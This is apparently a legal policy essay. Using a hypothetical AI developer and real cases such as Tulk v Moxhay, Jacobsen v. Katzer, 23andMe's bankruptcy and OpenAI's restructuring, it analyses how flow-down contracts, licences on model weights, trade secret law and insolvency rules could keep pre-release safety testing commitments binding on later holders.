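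Identical wording is of little use if nobody checks compliance. *What is DFARS 7012?*, a guide from the compliance software vendor PreVeil, says that the Department of Defense suspended a requirement for outside cybersecurity assessments in July 2026, although contractors must still follow the clause. The GSA lets contractors rely partly on their subcontractors' own attestations. In Europe, the European Data Protection Board has advised that a controller need not routinely ask for subcontracts to check that its obligations have reached every processor, but can decide case by case whether to do so.

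That is sensible for a business with hundreds of suppliers handling routine data. Alder might have only five companies handling a dangerous model, so it can read every contract, and the Safety Trustee can inspect each company.

The Safety Trustee also needs to be a party to each contract. If Hazel promised only Cedar that it would protect the weights, a court might treat the Safety Trustee like the warehouse owner in *Moch*, who could not sue on the water company's contract with the city. Cedar might not want to sue Hazel, especially if both had profited from the breach.

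Getting those signatures may be the hardest part. The Department of Defense can insist on its clause because its suppliers want the work. Alder is also a customer, but it depends on Cedar for most of its computing and may account for only a small part of Cedar's sales. Cedar could refuse to accept inspections or liability for Hazel, and Alder might not be able to find another provider.

Alder could then ask for less and rely more on technical controls. Some chips can keep a model encrypted in memory while it runs, so Alder could keep the keys until the evaluator had finished. Cedar would still control the machines, but it could not open the model to customers simply by changing a setting. Alder would also need to stop its own staff from handing over the keys early, perhaps by requiring the Safety Trustee's approval to use them for a release.

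## Licence terms attached to model weights

Most of the clauses suggested for Alder work only if the recipient signs an agreement. Suppose Birch, which has bought Alder's weights and agreed to the testing rule, lets another company, Maple, copy them, and Maple signs nothing. Alder can sue Birch, but it has no contract with Maple. Under property law, a duty can instead attach to an asset and bind whoever owns it next.

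### Promises that run with land

In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it free of buildings. The land later passed to a Mr Moxhay, who wanted to build on it. His own deed contained no such promise, but he knew about the original one. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the Court of Chancery upheld an order against him. The Lord Chancellor reasoned that otherwise someone could buy restricted land cheaply and resell it for more the next day, free of the restriction. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about price in *Golden State*.

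Lawyers call a burden of this kind a servitude. Judges have long been suspicious of servitudes, and *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) groups their reasons into three concerns. The buyer may not know about the restriction, and the restriction may outlive its usefulness or harm outsiders, as racial covenants did. *Tulk* dealt with the first concern by binding only buyers who had notice. American states also had public land records, where buyers could look up restrictions.

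Alder's testing rule should cause little harm to outsiders, because it exists to protect them. It could become obsolete, since a capability that is alarming today may be ordinary in three years, but someone could be given the power to lift it. Giving later holders notice of the rule is harder. Alder can put it in a text file beside the weights, but anyone can delete that file, and no public register lists who holds which model.

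### Why goods are different

English judges at first extended the reasoning in *Tulk* to movable property, but by 1904 they had turned against it. In a case about a maker of shoe heel pads that printed a minimum price inside each box, a judge wrote, "You cannot in that way make conditions run with goods." American courts took a similar view. Van Houweling points out that the manufacturers in these cases were trying to fix prices, so it is unclear how much the judges objected to the restriction itself and how much to its purpose. Alder could argue that a testing rule is different because it does not keep prices high, but the judges wrote in general terms.

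The Supreme Court considered a more modern version in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties, bypassed a chip meant to prevent reuse, and refilled and resold the cartridges. Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The court held that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. The restriction might bind the first customer as a contract, but the refillers had signed nothing. Rantanen, a patent scholar, quotes the court's concern that goods in commerce should not carry a "legal cloud on title".

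Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue that the law should allow servitudes on goods, with registries and new technology to warn later buyers. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-wrapped property*, describes how companies already try to bind later owners through contract terms, a practice that spread from software licences to ordinary goods. A registry would suit frontier models better than cartridges, because there are few models and each is very valuable. But until a legislature creates one, Alder cannot count on a court to enforce restrictions on its weights against later owners, as the court did with the land in Leicester Square.

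### The copyright route

Software developers get around this problem with copyright licences. A copyright owner can stop anyone from copying a work, including people it has never dealt with, and a licence gives permission to copy on certain conditions. Someone who copies the work without meeting those conditions infringes the copyright, whether or not they signed anything.

The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the files "provided that" they described their changes and met other terms. Matthew Katzer's company allegedly put some of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

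The appeals court disagreed. It distinguished a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from a covenant, which is a separate promise that the owner can enforce only under contract law. "Provided that" usually signals a condition under California law, and the court held that the licence terms were conditions, so Katzer could be liable for copyright infringement. The court did not finally decide whether he was liable. Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008) notes that the case went back for findings on Jacobsen's likelihood of success.

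In 2010 another appeals court held that a licence term's wording is not enough by itself to make a breach infringement, and that the term must also be connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A ban on distributing copies of an untested model fits that requirement fairly well, but a ban on using a model for medical advice fits less well, because giving advice is not one of those rights.

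### Whether anyone owns the weights

This route requires a copyright in the weights, and Alder may not have one. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office said that someone who only prompts an AI system usually isn't the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and they regard weights as functional.

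The best reply is that courts protect compiled software even though no programmer writes its ones and zeros by hand. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software, unlike weights, is translated from code that a human wrote. A developer could also compare itself to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture without choosing each speck of colour, but a photographer can see and arrange the scene, whereas a developer cannot predict a single weight from its choice of data. Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument for most weights, though a court might protect a part of a model that engineers had edited deliberately.

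Alder could claim instead that its weights are a compilation of its training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt this too, because developers rarely own the data and collecting everything on the internet is not a creative selection. A developer could train a model to memorise text the developer owns, and claim copyright in that text. But this argument accepts that weights can contain copies of text, which would be awkward for a company accused of having illegal copies of books in its models.

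More recent decisions have not settled whether a developer owns the weights of its model. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author, but that case concerned a picture. Two decisions that November addressed whether a model contained other people's works. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

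*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that the EU's database right could cover weights as a collection of numbers. This right may offer a substitute for copyright because it protects investment and does not require an author. However, each item in a database must be meaningful on its own, and a single weight is not. The United States has no equivalent right.

### Trade secrets and contracts

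Trade secret law is more promising while the weights stay private. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret. The owner can then sue anyone who uses the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone with a duty to protect it or limit its use. This is close to the rule in *Tulk*, since Maple would be bound because of what it knew, even if it had signed nothing.

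However, Alder has to keep an interest in the secret. If it sells the weights outright, the secret may belong to Birch, which could then share it with anyone. The protection also ends if the weights become public. If Birch posted the file online, Alder could sue Birch but would have little chance of stopping the many people who downloaded it from using their copies.

A contract with Birch is the simplest protection, but Henderson and Lemley note that courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract term against copying something that copyright does not protect. A promise to wait for an outside evaluation requires more than not copying, so it should be safer. A negotiated sale agreement is also much stronger evidence of consent than terms on a download page.

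### Licences that travel with open models

Developers of open-weight models already try to make their restrictions bind later recipients of the weights. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) combine free access with a list of forbidden uses. The version released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 requires anyone who passes on the model, or a derivative of it, to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement and to notify the next user. Derivatives include models trained on the original's outputs. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models contain a similar clause. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires distributors to provide a copy of the agreement.

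Licence terms attached to model weights are flow-down clauses backed by any copyright in the weights. If there is none, the terms bind each recipient only by contract, and once someone passes the weights on without them, later recipients are not bound.

Many people who build a new model from an old one leave out the original licence terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licence changes within families of models on Hugging Face and finds that they mostly run from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The researchers could order the licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, and seven of the first eight were Gemma, Llama or RAIL licences. These figures cover only licences that changed, so they do not show what share of derivatives kept the original terms.

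The same thing happens when programmers build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the moves from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms in favour of a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 39% of them, a component with an unknown licence went into a product with a definite one.

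A wrong label removes the notice on which both *Tulk* and trade secret law depend, although it doesn't give anyone rights that the person who applied it never had. A programmer who downloads a derivative marked with a standard open-source licence has no reason to suspect that the original model came with restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* therefore advises owners to combine a licence with a contract or controlled access.

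*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that downloads have been shifting from models with open-use licences towards those with acceptable-use policies. Even so, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences and about 21% had a use policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that later licences have added, removed and reworded the standard use restrictions, so a programmer who combines two models may have to follow two different sets.

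Enforcement has been rare. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms by late 2024, although people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of real people without consent. After the original Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting it, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that misused open models, but under state law. Henderson and Lemley prefer this kind of enforcement. They would have legislatures decide which uses are harmful, rather than companies through their licences.

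### What binds Birch and Maple

Suppose Alder licensed the weights to Birch on condition that nobody releases the model before the evaluation. Birch gave Maple a copy without a contract, and Maple now plans to release the model early.

| Basis for a claim | Against Birch | Against Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes | No |
| Covenant running with the weights | Not needed | Very unlikely in US courts |
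| Copyright | Only if the law protects weights | The same, even if Maple knew nothing of the condition |
| Trade secret | Yes, while the weights are secret | Only if Maple knew or should have known of Birch's duty |

Alder's best claim against Maple rests on the trade secret, so Alder should make sure Maple knows about the duty. A letter sent as soon as Alder learned of the transfer would make it much harder for Maple to plead ignorance, at least for anything it did afterwards. If Alder had sold the weights to Birch without keeping any rights, it would probably have no claim against Maple.

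### Restrictions and positive duties

Even in land law, a duty to do something binds later owners less readily than a duty to refrain. The promise in *Tulk* also required the buyer to maintain the garden, but later English courts confined the rule to restrictions. *Servitudes Reform* (1988) traces the refusal to attach affirmative duties to Roman law. In the United States, according to *Touch and Concern Is Dead, Long Live the Doctrine*, the American Law Institute's first summary of property law discouraged promises to pay money because they might bankrupt small landowners. American courts have since become more willing to enforce these promises, including promises to pay homeowners' association fees.

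The distinction makes sense because anyone can obey a restriction by doing nothing, while a positive duty costs money and may need a court to supervise the work. Alder should therefore write its rule as a ban on release until the evaluator has confirmed the safeguards. This is a true restriction because Maple can comply by not releasing the model, without paying for a test.

Other safety duties, such as watching for misuse after a release, repairing safeguards that fail and reporting accidents, can't be rewritten this way. A court is unlikely to impose them on a third party because of a licence file that came with the weights.

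California used a statute to pass a positive duty on to licensees. Its 2024 AI Transparency Act requires providers of certain AI systems to put a hidden label in the content those systems generate. A provider that licenses such a system must require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act itself then obliges the licensee to stop using the system, so that duty doesn't depend on copyright or the wording of the licence. A similar statute on testing could also bind Maple if it covered everyone who held the weights, not just licensees.

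### Keeping an interest in the weights

Alder can improve its position by keeping some rights when it hands over the file. In *Lexmark*, the Supreme Court explained that a patent owner gives up its patent rights in an item by selling it, but may keep some of its rights when it grants a licence. Choosing a licence over a sale similarly helps Alder with trade secrets. But courts can treat a supposed licence as a sale if the recipient pays once, keeps the copy forever and faces few restrictions. A licence also creates a continuing contract, which a bankruptcy trustee might reject if Alder became insolvent.

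A second option is a security interest, the right a lender takes in a borrower's property in case of default. It can secure a promise to act as well as a debt. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a public filing gives notice, and the interest usually follows the property to a buyer. Birch could grant the Safety Trustee a security interest in the weights.

A security interest suits weights badly, although it looks like the missing registry. A trustee who seized Birch's copy would leave Maple's running. Customers who take ordinary non-exclusive licences from Birch may also hold them free of the interest. The usual remedy is to sell the property and keep what is owed, but a safety nonprofit should not sell a dangerous model. A security interest in Birch's servers would be more useful because nobody can copy a server, though Birch's banks would probably want first claim on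 them.

Split ownership seems better. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy explains that lasting limits on land need a transferred property interest, because a court may not enforce a contract after both original parties have gone. Landowners often give such an interest to a conservation trust, which can object to building long after they have sold. Alder could similarly transfer its rights in the weights to the Safety Trustee and take back a licence to use them. Joint ownership would be a mistake, because each co-owner of a US copyright can normally use the work, and let others use it, without the other's consent. When Alder sold the model, Birch would need its own licence from the trustee:

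> (a) The Safety Trustee owns all rights in the Weights, including any copyright and trade secrets. Birch receives only a licence.
> (b) Birch may copy and run the Weights for its own research.
> (c) Birch may let others use the model only after the Evaluator has confirmed its safeguards.
> (d) Birch may give a copy of the Weights only to a person who has accepted these terms in a licence from the Safety Trustee.
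> (e) Birch will keep the Weights secret and attach these terms to every copy.
> (f) If Birch breaks (c), (d) or (e), its licence ends and it must delete every copy.

The third paragraph uses the "provided that" wording from *Jacobsen* in case a court finds that copyright covers weights. The fifth preserves the trade secret in case a court finds that copyright does not cover them. Because of the secrecy rule, a developer planning to publish its weights could not use this licence, even after the model had passed its evaluation.

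Investors may dislike having a nonprofit hold title to the company's most valuable asset. Alder could limit the trustee's power by requiring it to grant a licence to any buyer who accepts the testing rule. The trustee would then have no say over price or the choice of buyer.

The trustee would still need to find out that Maple had a copy. Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures than on doubtful legal terms. The encryption suggested for Cedar would help here too, because Maple could not use the file without a key from the trustee. Technical measures can be defeated, as refillers showed with Lexmark's chip, but the refillers could practise on a steady supply of empty cartridges, while Maple would have only one encrypted file.

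## Insolvency of an AI developer

An investor's threat to seek damages for a broken promise means little once the company cannot pay its debts, and US bankruptcy law also gives the company ways to get out of its contracts. Both problems arise in the insolvency sale, the last of Alder's restructurings.

### What bankruptcy does to a promise

Alder would probably file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which usually leaves a company's managers in charge while they reorganise or sell the business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells everything. In both cases the company's property goes into an "estate" for the benefit of its creditors.

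The filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing Alder over earlier obligations or taking its property without the court's permission. An investor who wanted an order against an early release would first have to persuade the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay.

Alder could then reject the investor's contract. Section 365 of the Code lets a bankrupt company reject an "executory" contract, which Hawkins's *Bankruptcy* (2019) defines as one that neither party has finished performing. Rejection counts as a breach, so the investor would get a claim for damages and share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. That share can be small. After a data breach at the DNA-testing company 23andMe, 42 states settled their claims in its bankruptcy for $150 million, but its estate could pay only $18 million (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Paxton Secures $150 Million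 Settlement Against 23andMe Over Data Breach*, 2026). If the investor had already paid Alder everything it owed, the contract might not be executory, but the investor would still have only a claim for money.

Rejecting a contract does not revoke rights that the company has already granted. Tempnology, a sportswear fabric maker, had licensed its trademarks to a distributor, Mission Product. It filed for bankruptcy, rejected the licence and argued that Mission could no longer use the marks. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Tempnology in 2019, as SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it", as quoted by the news service Reorg.

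This distinction favours the split ownership suggested earlier, in which the nonprofit Safety Trustee owns the rights in the weights and Alder keeps a licence. A bankruptcy estate gets only what the company had, so Alder's creditors would get only the licence. But if Alder transferred the rights for nothing while insolvent, a court could reverse the transfer as fraudulent.

Section 363(f) allows a court, under certain conditions, to approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property. Courts have read "interests" broadly. After American Airlines bought the bankrupt airline TWA in 2001, a federal appeals court held that American did not have to honour travel vouchers that some TWA flight attendants held from the settlement of a sex discrimination suit. In *Golden State*, by contrast, a buyer outside bankruptcy had to reinstate a worker whom the seller had illegally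 fired. A buyer of Alder's weights would ask for a free-and-clear order to remove any doubt about whether the testing promise binds it.

Alder might instead reorganise and give a new owner its shares. Unlike an ordinary share sale, a Chapter 11 plan can discharge a continuing company's old debts, so the investor could lose its claim even though Alder still held the weights.

A clause that moved the weights to the Safety Trustee as soon as Alder filed for bankruptcy would usually fail, because the Code overrides most terms that take property from a company for going bankrupt. It also overrides many terms triggered by the company's financial condition, so a trigger based on low cash would often fail too unless the transfer was complete before the filing. A safer trigger would be a lapse that could also happen at a solvent company, such as leaving the weights without a security team for a week.

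### When a safety duty is a debt

Government regulators are in a stronger position than investors. The automatic stay does not stop regulators from using their police powers to protect health and safety, although they usually cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. Section 959(b) of the federal judicial code also requires a company that keeps operating in bankruptcy to obey state law.

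The harder cases concern duties that cost money to perform. William Kovacs ran a hazardous-waste business in Ohio and had agreed to a court order to clean up its site. When he failed to comply, the state had a receiver take over the site, and Kovacs filed for bankruptcy. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the clean-up duty had become a debt that bankruptcy could discharge, because with the receiver in possession of the site, Kovacs could contribute only money.

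The decision was narrow. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Kovacs* notes that bankruptcy had not discharged the parts of the order that prohibited conduct, and that whoever possessed the site still had to obey environmental law. In 2009 another federal court refused to discharge an order requiring Apex Oil to clean up contaminated groundwater, even though Apex would have to pay a contractor to do it. Palmese, writing for the American Bankruptcy Institute, explains that the relevant statute did not allow the government to accept money instead of a cleanup.

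Alder's testing rule is a prohibition, so if a statute imposed it, it should survive bankruptcy under the reasoning in *Kovacs* and limit what Alder's estate may do. If only the investor's contract imposed it, a court would probably treat it as a debt, because under the Code a right to an injunction is a claim when breaking the promise also gives rise to damages. That debt could be worth a few cents on the dollar.

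SB 53 does not yet provide such a limit, because Alder could amend its framework before the sale. The state would also have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy case.

*Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) dealt with property that creditors did not want. Quanta Resources had processed waste oil at two sites, and some of the oil was contaminated with toxic chemicals. A bankruptcy trustee may normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, and the property then reverts to the bankrupt company, as JD Supra explains. Quanta's trustee abandoned both sites, which ended the security measures that had kept out intruders and prevented fires. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

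Similarly, a two-year-old AI model might be worth nothing to buyers but still be able to help someone plan a serious attack. If Alder's trustee stopped paying for security, California could argue that this violated SB 53, which requires a framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. But the court in *Midlantic* called its exception narrow and excluded speculative harm. Alder's evaluator hasn't finished its work, so the trustee could reply that nobody has identified a hazard, and this argument would be stronger the less testing Alder had done.

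### Toysmart's customer list

Bankruptcy courts have more experience with promises about customer data, which, like model weights, are easy to copy and often valuable. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told visitors that their personal information "is never shared with a third party". It closed in May 2000 and offered its customer list for sale.

The FTC sued for deception and reached a settlement in July. The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only with its whole website, and only to a company in a related market that agreed to be its successor for the customer information. The buyer would have to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' consent before using the old data in new ways. If the court did not approve such a sale or reorganisation within a year, Toysmart would have to destroy the list.

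Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Orson Swindle thought the agency should not allow any sale because "'never' really means never". Thompson, in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, supported the settlement because he thought a qualified buyer would stand in Toysmart's shoes. Swindle read the promise better, since a successor is still a third party from the customer's point of view. But the settlement was a useful compromise because it let creditors recover some value from the list while keeping the buyer bound by the policy.

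Nobody found out whether it would work. InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reported that the judge postponed a ruling until a buyer acceptable to the creditors appeared. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed, according to *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001).

In 2005, Congress amended the Bankruptcy Code to restrict sales of personal information by companies whose privacy policies forbid transferring it to unaffiliated parties. The estate may sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed, the court has considered the circumstances, and no one has shown that the sale would break other laws. The rule applies only to personal information, so it would not cover Alder's weights.

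### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 while holding the genetic data of roughly 15 million customers. About 1.9 million of them deleted their accounts during the case. Judge Brian Walsh's opinion in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (Bankr. E.D. Mo.) describes an auction with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won the auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, had bid $146 million. TTAM later offered $305 million, and Regeneron declined to raise its bid in a final round.

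23andMe's privacy statement had contained a successor clause since 2007. It told customers that the company might sell their data along with its business and that the statement would bind the buyer. The first part helped 23andMe in court, because Walsh found that the statement authorised the sale. Alder should be careful about mentioning a future sale in its safety policy, because a sentence meant to bind the buyer could also be used as evidence that Alder had reserved the right to sell.

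Walsh also held that only the formal policy in force on the day of filing counted for the ombudsman rule. He acknowledged that a company could rewrite its policy just before bankruptcy, but thought the damage would be limited because other laws still applied to the sale.

More than thirty states and the District of Columbia objected. Most dropped their opposition before or during the hearing, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Their laws required a genetic-testing company to get each customer's separate consent before transferring the customer's data to someone else. 23andMe argued that bankruptcy law overrode this requirement as long as its privacy policy allowed the sale. Walsh rejected the argument because it would let a bankrupt company ignore any state limit on selling personal data by publishing a loose enough policy.

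The states still lost because of how the parties arranged the deal. 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that the subsidiary was not a third party for this purpose, and that the state laws did not regulate who owned a testing company. He declined the states' request to treat the two steps as one, partly because TTAM could have reached the same result by taking ownership of 23andMe itself under a Chapter 11 plan. No data would have moved, so no consent would have been needed. That route would have taken months and cost 23andMe an estimated $20 million.

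*The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (Credit Slips, 2025) agrees with the result but calls one step in the court's reasoning the weakest link. Some transfers, such as giving data to a new employee, must fall outside the consent rule, but it does not follow that this one did. Walsh answered that the business would continue with the same staff, policies and founder, and added that moving data to an affiliate that marketed drugs could be different. His reasoning is therefore less useful to a buyer who plans to change what the company does, the kind of buyer that worries Alder's investor.

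### What the objectors obtained

The states did better in negotiation than in court. TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including the right to delete data, and not to share personal information with insurers. It also agreed to obey privacy laws even where those laws might exempt nonprofits, and to set up an advisory board within ninety days of the sale. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) adds that any later buyer of the data must adopt TTAM's privacy commitments, and that TTAM must report on its practices to the state on request. The court ordered independent audits, with confidential summaries for state regulators who ask, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*.

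The court-appointed ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, recommended that customers be asked to consent before the transfer, or at least before TTAM used their data. Walsh thought that if consent were required, the parties would switch to the Chapter 11 plan, which needed no consent and did not include TTAM's extra promises.

Richards also proposed that TTAM be bound not to use the data against customers' best interests. Walsh called this creative but impractical, because nobody had settled who would decide what the duty required, who could enforce it or which tribunal would hear disputes, and he had no power to create those arrangements himself. Alder could answer those questions before it ran into financial trouble. Its contract already names an evaluator to judge the safeguards, a nonprofit to enforce the rule and a panel to settle disputes, so a judge would only have to make the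 buyer accept them.

California asked three courts to delay the sale, and White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update* reports that the deal closed in July 2025, after the last court refused. By then it was too late for an appeal to do much, because the Code largely protects a completed sale to a good-faith buyer from reversal. California continued its challenge until October 2026, when it accepted $6 million to settle this dispute and its data-breach claims, subject to court approval (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026)). Customers kept their right to delete their data, but the public would have no similar right to withdraw from the risks of an AI model.

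The restrictions that come with TTAM's nonprofit status may last longer than its promises. If it closed, its assets would have to go to a nonprofit with a similar mission, according to Observer's *Anne Wojcicki on 23andMe's Second Life* (2026). The Bankruptcy Code supports this by letting a nonprofit in bankruptcy transfer property only as the law governing nonprofits allows.

### Guarding and selling Alder's weights

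While a buyer is likely, Alder's creditors have reason to protect the weights, which are valuable partly because they are secret. The estate can pay for security ahead of most old debts because it is a cost of preserving the estate's property. But the engineers who understand that security may leave when their pay becomes uncertain, and a Chapter 7 trustee is more likely to be a lawyer than a security expert. Cedar, the cloud supplier, may have the only staff still monitoring the servers.

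The automatic stay prevents an ordinary creditor from seizing the weights. A lender whose loan is secured by the weights can ask the court to lift the stay, or can use the debt Alder owes it as its bid at the auction. A lender owed $200 million could bid that much without paying any cash. If it won, it would own a model it had never promised to test.

Lenders have so far found hardware easier to value than models. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. A loan secured on all of a developer's assets could still cover its weights without mentioning them. Lenders can also act before any stay begins. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, became insolvent in May 2025 after a lender took $37 million from its accounts. Alder's loan agreements should therefore require a lender to accept the testing rule before it takes possession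 of the weights or sells them.

An auction makes the promise harder to keep because keeping it costs the buyer money. Suppose Birch offers $300 million for the weights and accepts the testing rule, while a rival offers $320 million and refuses the rule. Alder's managers have to consider the company's creditors, who would lose $20 million if Birch won. The managers could defend choosing Birch if state attorneys general were likely to spend months objecting to the rival's bid. Walsh also wrote that ignoring privacy interests could at some point show poor business judgment, and another judge might say the same about public safety. Neither argument is as secure as a rule that the rival had to meet.

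Some restrictions on an asset survive insolvency. Walsh relied on an earlier case in which a trustee could not sell certificates issued by a farm cooperative without the approval that its bylaws required. The investor could argue that Alder's ban on transferring weights should survive too. But the certificates existed only because of the cooperative's rules, whereas the weights would exist without Alder's contract. The restriction would have a much stronger basis if the Safety Trustee owned the weights.

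### Administration in the United Kingdom

In UK administration, an outside insolvency practitioner replaces the directors, and a moratorium holds off creditors. An administrator has no equivalent of section 365's formal power to reject contracts, but can often have the company stop performing them and leave the other side with an unsecured claim, so Alder's investor would be no better off than under section 365.

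When a company cannot afford its safety duties, English law has favoured creditors more than *Midlantic* did. In 1999 the Court of Appeal let liquidators give up waste-management licences along with the duties attached to them, which left more money for creditors. In 2013 Scottish judges refused to allow the same for abandoned coal mines.

The UK's special regimes for essential services are a more promising model. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, its administrators' legal objective was to keep customers supplied, and the government lent money for this. A similar regime for AI could make securing the model weights an administrator's first duty, ahead of raising money for creditors. It would need public funding or a levy on developers, because an insolvent company may have no money to pay guards.

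### A safety ombudsman, a reserve fund and a duty to delete

Congress could extend the privacy ombudsman rule to model weights. An ombudsman would give the judge an independent account of the risks, which no creditor has much reason to provide. But Richards could not say with confidence whether 23andMe's sale complied with its policies, and Walsh rejected his main recommendations. An ombudsman for model safety would need a substantive rule to apply, for example:

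> The court may not approve a sale of a Covered Model's weights, or a plan that changes who controls them, until the new holder has accepted in writing the testing terms that bound the debtor at any time in the year before it filed.

The reference to a plan would close the route that TTAM kept in reserve, and the one-year period would stop Alder from deleting its policy just before bankruptcy. Creditors, who may be victims themselves, would bear the cost. Most of 23andMe's main creditors were people whose data hackers had stolen, and a lower price would have left less for them. But an outside evaluation should cost far less than a frontier model is worth, so the loss to Alder's creditors would usually be modest.

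A reserve fund would pay for guarding Alder's weights before a sale. Nuclear operators must set money aside for dismantling their plants, as the owners of Indian Point did. If guarding the weights cost $300,000 a month, the fund would need $3.6 million for a year. Alder should pay this to the Safety Trustee while it is solvent, on terms that prevent creditors from claiming the money until the weights are sold or destroyed. The fund could also pay key security staff to stay.

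Putting the decryption keys in escrow with the Safety Trustee would prevent a hurried administrator from handing over a usable model by mistake, but it would not settle who is entitled to the model. If the weights belonged to the estate, a bankruptcy judge could still order the Safety Trustee to surrender the keys.

Deletion is the most complete protection, but it destroys what creditors hope to sell. A contract that required Alder to delete its weights if it went bankrupt would probably be unenforceable. A statute could impose a better rule, based on Toysmart's settlement, that gives the estate a year to find a buyer who accepts the testing terms and requires it to delete the model if it finds none. Someone would have to verify that Cedar and any other host had also deleted their copies and backups.

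The Safety Trustee could also do what Disney's subsidiary did and pay creditors to have the asset destroyed. For an old model that nobody else wants, this might take only a small part of the reserve fund. For Alder's newest model, the nonprofit would have to outbid companies that expect to make money from it.

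## The OpenAI restructuring agreements, clause by clause

Nobody has tested the clauses drafted for Alder, but OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general address the same problem in a real case. The officials negotiated them while the company was restructuring.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to restrict the nonprofit to charitable work and let a for-profit company run the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed for changes. Under the final plan, completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) controls a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation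 held 26% of the equity, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%.

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments as conditions. The department explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". An official can therefore sue on the public's behalf, which is not true of most safety commitments.

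### Language that follows the work

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. The phrase comes from a 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, so "the Corporation" is presumably the nonprofit. If OpenAI moved its next training run to a sister company that the foundation also controlled, the committee would still have oversight.

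The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI Group must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

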